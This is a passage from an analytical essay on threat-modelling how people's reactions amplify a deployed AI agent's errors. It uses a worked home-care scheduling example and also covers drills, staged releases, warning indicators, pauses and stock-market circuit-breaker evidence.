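The delay matters as much as the gain. By 10 p.m. on the first day, the company has missed about 49 visits at the ordinary day's gain of 0.6 and about 114 at the bad day's gain of 0.9. Most of the damage at 0.6 has happened by then, but much of the damage at 0.9 is still to come. If the coordinator takes the stopping action at 9 a.m., just after the first round of diversions, the totals are 32 and 38 missed visits, so the company doesn't need to know the gain precisely if it can stop the loop that early.

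These totals don't show who is harmed. For a quarter of the missed visits, nobody phones to report the absence, perhaps because the client lives alone or has dementia. Diversions send carers to clients whose families complain, and some of the clients they skip will have nobody to complain for them. The warning signs therefore include phone calls as well as missing notes.

The stopping action needs a named person with the authority to take it. In AI companies' published safety frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a model's use early but none with the power to cut it back. The companies may have such a role internally. At the home-care company, a coordinator who must first reach a manager at 9 a.m. on a Monday could easily lose another two hours.

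A different reaction needs its own entry in the threat model. For example, a carer might notice that a client was skipped, visit the client after her shift and tell nobody, which reduces the harm but hides the error.

### When to stop adding reactions

Any reaction can provoke another. For example, diverted carers may stop answering the phone, coordinators may then call more of them, and some carers may resign. An analyst could keep adding reactions until the diagram became very large.

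A practical rule is to add another reaction only if it could change what the organisation decides to do. Suppose the home-care company can put right at most 60 missed visits a day. An initial error of 20 stays within that limit as long as the gain is no more than:

1 − 20/60 = 0.67

The ordinary-day gain is 0.6, so the reactions that the analyst leaves out can add a total of about 0.07 before the decision changes. Worried families might ring the evening before to check the next day's visit. This would keep coordinators busy but add 0.03 at most, so the analyst could note it without studying it further. If carers instead started marking visits as done early so that nobody diverted them, that might add 0.1 and raise the total to about 67 visits, so the analyst would need to study that reaction properly.

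On the short-staffed day, the gain of 0.9 is far over the limit. The company has to change how the agent closes visits whatever else people do, so adding more reactions to the threat model would take work without affecting the decision. Under the rule, the model needs the most detail when the gain is close to the limit.

The analyst should add up the omitted gains, since five small ones can matter as much as one large one. The entry should include any reaction that could disable the stopping action, however small its gain, such as calls that jam the phone line and keep the coordinator from reaching reserve staff. It should also include the likely response to the stopping action itself, even if the gain is small, because remedies can backfire. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of detailed explanations that are meant to help people judge an AI's advice but tire them into accepting it more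 readily. At the home-care company, carers who suddenly have to write a note for every visit might start writing the notes in advance.

### The objection that such models are speculative

A sceptic could say that an analyst can invent a plausible reaction to anything, and that no evidence could ever prove the analyst wrong. The analyst could count the predicted reaction as confirmation if it happened, and otherwise say that people reacted differently that day.

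This criticism is fair for an entry such as "staff may lose trust in the agent", which fits almost any outcome. The methods also leave plenty of room for judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts using the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They used language models to suggest some of the candidate hazards, and they chose not to rank the results because rankings without operational data would look more precise than they were.

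The home-care entry is easier to refute because the company can count what each number describes. Suppose that after a month the company has recorded 40 diversions, and only 4 of them led to a skipped visit that the agent closed. Each diversion then causes 0.1 missed visits instead of 1, the gain is 0.06, and 20 errors lead to about 21 missed visits. The loop exists but has little effect, and the analyst should say so in the entry. Until the company has these counts, the analyst should label each number as measured, borrowed from another setting or guessed.

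Testing individual steps is also fairer than waiting to see whether the predicted total comes true. If the company reads the entry and fixes the agent, the 200 missed visits won't happen, but that doesn't mean the prediction was wrong.

There is some evidence that this kind of analysis finds real problems. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the right defect is easier to recognise after an incident. A stricter test would also count how many of the scenarios identified by the analysis never happened, and compare the method with the same engineers' unaided judgement.

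A threat model entry that stops at 20 missed visits is also speculative, because it assumes that human responses add no further harm. The objection that modeling these responses is speculative is strongest for very large disasters, where analysts can test the individual steps but nobody can, or should, test the whole sequence.

### When amplification could become catastrophic

Two hundred missed visits would be a serious failure for one company, but a region's health services could cope. Amplification could probably become catastrophic only if the same agent worked in many places, people everywhere reacted to its errors in the same way at the same time, the gain was close to 1 or higher, the service was essential, and staff could no longer run it by hand.

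The conditions make one another worse. Wide deployment, for example, multiplies the initial errors and also uses up the reserve of staff that keeps the gain low. Suppose 100 home-care companies use the same agent, and a faulty update causes 20 errors at each of them on the same morning. If the gain stayed at 0.6, the 2,000 errors would lead to 5,000 missed visits. But companies that are short of carers hire them from the same few agencies, which can supply one company in trouble but not a hundred. Each company must then pull more carers from full rounds. If that raises the gain to 0.9 everywhere, the errors lead to 20,000 missed visits.

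Hammond and colleagues point out that only a few organisations can afford to build the most capable models, so many agents that look different may run on the same ones and share their faults. That makes simultaneous errors more likely, but it isn't evidence that people would react strongly enough to multiply them.

A manual fallback may matter most, as it did when London's ambulance dispatch software crashed in November 1992. If the home-care companies print each morning's list of visits, carers will still know where to go when the agent has altered the electronic list, which would otherwise be the only record.

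#### Sudden failure and slow accumulation

A catastrophe might develop without one enormous incident. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes, which are quick and obvious, from "accumulative" ones. Barrett and colleagues summarise an accumulative catastrophe as one in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up gradually until a trigger leads to a loss of control.

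Human responses could contribute to such a build-up. After each small failure, people repair the damage but may leave the system a little weaker. Staff who only watch an agent lose the skill to take over from it, residents switch off emergency alerts, and managers who see clean records close the paper system. None of these changes would look like a disaster, but together they could leave a society unable to cope with an ordinary fault. Carlucci and colleagues describe safeguards weakening simultaneously, which would be a version of this inside one company.

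The documented cases so far don't show such an outcome. The 2010 flash crash, the London dispatch failure and Waymo's trouble in San Francisco were each over within two days. The Horizon scandal lasted much longer and ruined people's lives, but it stayed within one organisation's network and eventually came to light.

People also changed their systems after several of these failures, so defences can accumulate as well as weaknesses. Counting only the weaknesses will overstate the danger.

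But most of these recoveries depended on people who could still do the work or judge the situation without the machine. London's dispatchers, for example, had used their earlier method until the morning the failure began. If AI agents gradually remove that ability, past recoveries are a poor guide to future ones. The cases also come mostly from narrow systems in a single city, company or market, so they give little evidence about one agent doing essential work in thousands of places.

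Catastrophic amplification is therefore possible but undemonstrated, so a threat model should not list it as the worst case in every entry. It should have its own entry where an essential service meets most of the five conditions, especially if the service has no manual fallback. Records could also help settle the argument about accumulation. Kasirzadeh's concern becomes more convincing if services take longer to recover each time a similar failure occurs and fewer of them can still operate by hand, and less convincing if recovery times hold steady or fall as agents spread.

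## Testing the threat model and limiting amplification

The home-care entry still depends on guesses, such as that 75% of missed visits lead to a phone call. The company can check many of them before a real failure. Some tests take an afternoon and others take months, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones and run the longer ones only for numbers that could change a decision.

### Tabletop exercises and simulations

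In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined incident. The organiser might tell the duty coordinator that it is 8:40 on Monday and two families have rung about visits the agent has marked as done. She says what she would do, and then the organiser tells her that three more have rung. Nobody mentions the faulty location data, because the coordinator wouldn't know about it yet.

These exercises are good at finding missing paths and gaps in authority. The coordinator may admit that she doesn't know how to stop the agent, or a carer may mention that carers swap visits by text message. US stock exchanges found a similar gap while preparing for a 2019 test of what would follow a fall large enough to close the markets for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges had different plans for reopening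 the next morning. They have since agreed on one procedure.

A tabletop exercise reveals little about how much human responses amplify an agent's errors, because participants are calm and have time to think when they describe what they would do. For example, the software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey described more care with permission requests than Anthropic's testers showed in practice.

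A computer simulation can show how the guesses combine. The company could simulate thousands of Mondays, varying how many families ring and how many reserve carers are free, and let the gain rise as the reserve runs out. If the number of reserve carers affects the total most, the company should count them first. But a simulation can't reveal a reaction that the analyst left out, and its results may look precise even if the guesses behind them are poor.

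### Language models as stand-ins for people

An analyst could make the simulation richer by having language models play the families and coordinators. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests this is useful for finding possible reactions but not for measuring them.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with the published results of a study of 50 people. Participants saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on 83% to 90% of confidently worded answers and 6% to 15% of hesitant ones, depending on the subject. The smallest model never relied on the AI, while another relied on most of the hesitant answers. Even the best model's rates differed from the participants' by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

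An error of that size would ruin the home-care calculation. If real families call after 75% of missed visits but simulated families call after 97.5%, the gain appears to be 0.78 instead of 0.6, and the predicted total is 91 missed visits instead of 50. But one large model in Wang and Hu's study put the conditions in nearly the same order as people did, so a model may help identify which situations to test with people. Wang and Hu tested fairly old open models, and newer ones might do better.

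More capable models don't reliably simulate users more realistically, though. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same airline and shop customers, served by the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the simulated customers were too helpful: they gave all the details at once, stayed polite, and tended to try another approach where people complained. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people in the study, some habits improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

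This bias is dangerous for a threat model because frustrated people are most likely to call again, override the agent or leave. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers might be even less patient.

Simulated traders can also be more rational than real ones. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) put language models in a market experiment known to produce price bubbles among people. The models mostly traded near the asset's true value, and their strategies varied less than people's did. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that some models do form bubbles, but that more capable ones, such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash, predict the true value. More capable models may therefore be less accurate at simulating traders who panic.

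Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulated customers matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well, so a simulation could miss the reactions of some groups more than others.

Language models can also produce reactions that people don't have. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Simulated families that react as the analyst predicted therefore only weakly confirm the prediction.

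Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with real ones. Suppose the company knows that 68 of 100 randomly chosen families rang after a missed visit. A model given the same cases predicts that 88 would ring, which is 20 percentage points too high. If the model then predicts 90% for 1,000 other families, the corrected estimate is 70%. The correction works only if the 100 families represent the rest, and it adds precision only if the model's answers track real differences between families.

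Models are also useful for rehearsing a test. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses them to try out an experiment's design before people take part. The home-care company could do the same to find confusing instructions before it uses its coordinators' time.

### Drills with planted errors

In a drill, the organiser plants errors and real staff respond to them. The home-care company could add 20 fictional clients to the schedule and have the agent mark their visits as done. Office staff then phone the coordinator, posing as worried relatives, and an observer records how long she takes to suspect the agent and how many carers she tries to divert. The observer cancels each diversion before a real client loses a visit.

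This measures how often a call leads to a diversion and how quickly someone stops the agent. It can't measure how many families would ring, since the pretend relatives follow a script. It also needs enough planted errors to give a useful estimate. If staff catch 12 of 40, the best estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 46%.

Staff who know a drill is under way will look harder, so the company should tell them that drills happen but not when. If drills are frequent, staff may mistake a real fault for a planted one, so the organiser should keep a list of every planted record and be easy to reach.

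A drill can cause an emergency. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency had no plan for correcting a false alert and took 38 minutes to correct this one.

### Staged release and hold-outs

In a staged release, an organisation gives the agent to one branch, then to several, then to all. The people and the consequences are real, so the organisation can measure the gain around the whole loop instead of at only a few steps. Each stage should last long enough for the slowest important loop to repeat several times. The organisation should also remove safeguards one at a time, rather than several at once as London's ambulance managers did in 1992, so that it can tell which ones matter.

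An early stage can miss problems that depend on scale. A home-care branch in trouble can borrow carers from 19 others, but not if all 20 are in trouble at once. The first branch may also have volunteered because its staff like new technology, which would make it unrepresentative.

A randomised hold-out withholds the agent's output from a random group of people and compares them with people who see it. This separates people's reactions to the agent from the effects of outside events, as in Luo and colleagues' study of bedtime videos.

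Hold-outs fail when the groups affect each other. Suppose home-care clients normally make 3 calls a day per 100 clients. The agent texts half of 1,000 clients about possible delays, and the resulting calls jam the phone line, so everyone who calls has to try again. That day, the texted clients make 22 calls per 100 and the others make 13. The difference of 9 per 100 suggests that the texts caused 45 extra calls among the 500 texted clients. But compared with a normal day, the texted clients made 95 extra calls and the others made 50, for a total of 145.

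The company can reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole branches that have separate phone lines. This leaves fewer groups to compare, so the result will be less precise and the test will take longer. A hold-out may also be unethical if it withholds something people need, such as a warning.

### Indicators to watch

Once the agent is in use, the company needs to watch for signs that people's behaviour is changing. Those signs are hard to interpret without a record of how people normally behaved before deployment.

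| Indicator | What it may suggest | Innocent explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repeat contacts | People aren't getting help and are ringing again | Staff asked them to ring back; several clients share a phone | Ask a sample of callers why they rang |
| Override rate jumps | The agent has got worse, or staff have lost trust in it | Harder cases, a new policy or new staff | Recheck a random sample of overrides |
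| Override rate falls to near zero | Staff approve everything or have moved to a workaround | The agent has improved; an update hid the override button | Plant a few errors and watch people work |
| More people log off | They are withdrawing, or gaming the agent as a group | A shift change, a holiday or a network fault | See whether they return together and what they gain |
| The oldest case in the queue gets older | Staff are doing easy cases first or can't keep up | A few cases are waiting for outside information | Read the ten oldest cases |
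| Users suddenly agree | Many are following the same output without checking | The answer is obvious, or they face the same real event | Compare with people who haven't seen the output |

The age of the oldest case is often more informative than the length of the queue. If staff close 30 easy cases a day and leave the difficult ones, the queue may stay the same length while a few people wait for weeks. A queue can also get shorter because people have given up.

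Innocent explanations usually fit one indicator better than several. When overrides fall to zero, the agent may well have improved if complaints fall too, but staff have probably stopped checking if repeat calls rise.

Watching too many indicators produces frequent false alarms. If a company tracks 20 and each gives a false alarm on 1% of days, it can expect at least one on about 18% of days. Managers may soon ignore them all, as people do with other frequent alarms. It is better to choose a few indicators that match the entries in the threat model and to name the person who must act on each.

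### Controls that weaken a loop

A pause stops the agent, or the people reacting to it, until someone can find out what is wrong. It works best when it stops everyone at once, as the futures exchange's pause did on 6 May 2010. In March 2020, US share markets stopped automatically, but futures staff had to stop trading by hand after hearing about it on a conference call. According to the MWCB Working Group, this took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays. A company should measure how long a pause takes to reach everyone, including any phone call it depends on.

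A rate limit caps how much the agent or its users can do in an hour. The evidence that such limits work is fairly good. Fixed budgets prevented panic orders in Long and colleagues' supply-chain experiments, and limits on new requests helped overloaded computers recover. At the home-care company, a limit of three diversions an hour would slow the loop, but clients still waiting would need help some other way.

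Staggering messages spreads out the response. If 6% of families ring soon after a text, sending 1,000 texts at once produces 60 calls, too many for an office that can take 30 an hour. Sending 250 an hour produces about 15 calls an hour. For the same reason, engineers add random delays so that computers don't all retry at once. There is less evidence that staggering works for messages to people, who may hear the news from a neighbour first. Staggering is also unsuitable for urgent warnings.

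A prompt correction can stop a reaction while it is still growing, as the White House's denial of the tariff headline did in April 2025. The organisation should write the message in advance and decide who can send it. Only people who saw the error should receive the message, since the clinic's apology alarmed patients whose bookings were correct.

Spare staff keep amplification from rising during a bad hour. London's ambulance service answered calls much faster after it added call takers, although it had also returned to its older dispatch method. Spare staff look wasteful on quiet days, so managers tend to cut them. An organisation can protect these positions by giving the staff useful work that they can drop immediately.

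A working manual channel lets people carry on without the agent, as London's dispatchers did when their software crashed. Staff need to practise using it, and someone has to enter their work into the agent's records afterwards. Otherwise the manual channel can create new errors, as the clinic's paper list did.

Variety among agents should make it less likely that they all fail or panic together, though the evidence for this is mostly theoretical so far. Buying agents from different suppliers doesn't guarantee variety. Joo and colleagues tested four models, and a typhoon warning raised average costs with all of them. A direct check is to give the agents the same false report and count how many respond in the same way.

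An organisation may not be able to apply the controls it needs. Reid and colleagues observe that controls become harder for an organisation to apply as its agents start to deal with other organisations' agents. The home-care company can pause its own agent, but it can't stop every competitor's agent from hiring the same reserve carers.

### How traders respond to a circuit breaker

People react to controls as well as to errors. The best evidence comes from stock-market circuit breakers, rules that stop trading when prices move by a set amount. Suppose an investor plans to sell 1,000 shares over the day, but the market is close to a level that would halt trading until the next day. She may sell them all immediately. If enough people do the same, their sales push the market to that level. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

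US stock markets had an early case of this problem on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% stopped trading for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the market had fallen far enough to close for the day. The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and industry advisers, reports a consensus that the limits were too low. Some thought that setting them so close together had added to the selling. The exchanges then chose much wider limits of 10%, 20% and 30%, but these proved too wide in May 2010, when the market dropped about 9% without a halt.

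Regulators approved the current limits in 2012. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

China introduced an index-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day, so after the first halt the market was two percentage points from closing. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33 p.m., less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached 5% at 9:42 a.m. and closed for the day about a minute after it reopened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, the regulator said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect" on sellers.

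Studies of those two days partly support the regulator. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) examined more than 30 million observations of Chinese share trading. It found that prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit, and that the effect was stronger for the limit that closed the market for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues) found a narrower effect in share-index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely near a limit, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not change.

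Jian and colleagues also checked a period before the breaker existed and found no such link, which strengthens the case that the rule affected behaviour. They add that no major economic news arrived while the breaker was in force. That is doubtful, because SHINE reports that the slump on 7 January followed a sharp devaluation of the yuan, and that investors feared large sales because a ban on selling by major shareholders was about to expire. The breaker probably made the falls worse, but two days of trading are too few to measure by how much.

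The American evidence is more mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which a coming halt makes shares riskier to hold, so buyers demand a lower price. They also studied US index futures from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards sharp falls all rose as the market neared a limit.

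The 7% limit triggered trading halts four times in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that neither the 7% nor the 13% limit had drawn prices toward it. It drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the market has never reached. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts.

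Both groups have an interest in defending the rule, though that doesn't make them wrong. A bigger weakness is that three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second. Traders were reacting to overnight news and had little time to rush ahead of a halt. Only the halt on 18 March came after the market had slid towards the limit over a couple of hours.

The studies suggest that a rush is more likely when a limit is close to normal daily price movements and the halt is long. Consistent with this, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down as individual shares neared their daily limits. A share that reaches its limit can still trade within it, whereas a market-wide halt stops all trading. Hui Chen, the lead researcher on the American study, told Vereckey that regulators should look for direct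 signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone.

The same thing could happen with a control on an AI agent. If a shop announces that its refund agent will stop at noon for checks, customers will hurry to claim before then. If coordinators know that they can divert only three carers an hour, they may use all three early in case they need them later. People have less reason to rush when a pause is short, has a definite end, and leaves them another way to get help.

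### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer should ask for evidence with each answer, such as a count, a recording or the date of the last drill.

1. Does each entry start from a specific error and follow people's reactions until they affect the agent, its data or a resource that others need?
2. Does it include people outside the organisation and people who correct errors unofficially?
3. Does it label each number as measured, borrowed or guessed, and give a range for the gain?
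4. Has anyone looked for errors that staff or customers keep out of the records?
5. Have real staff faced planted errors during a busy period, and how many did they catch?
6. Did the staged release last for several trips round the slowest important loop?
7. Does each warning indicator have a normal range from before deployment and a named person who will act on it?
8. Has that person used the stopping action and the manual channel in practice, and how long did each take?
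9. Does the entry predict how people will respond to each control?
10. Did any test change the entry, and does the entry state when to revise it? Gilbert and colleagues ask for such conditions in their reward reports, which they intend as "living documents".
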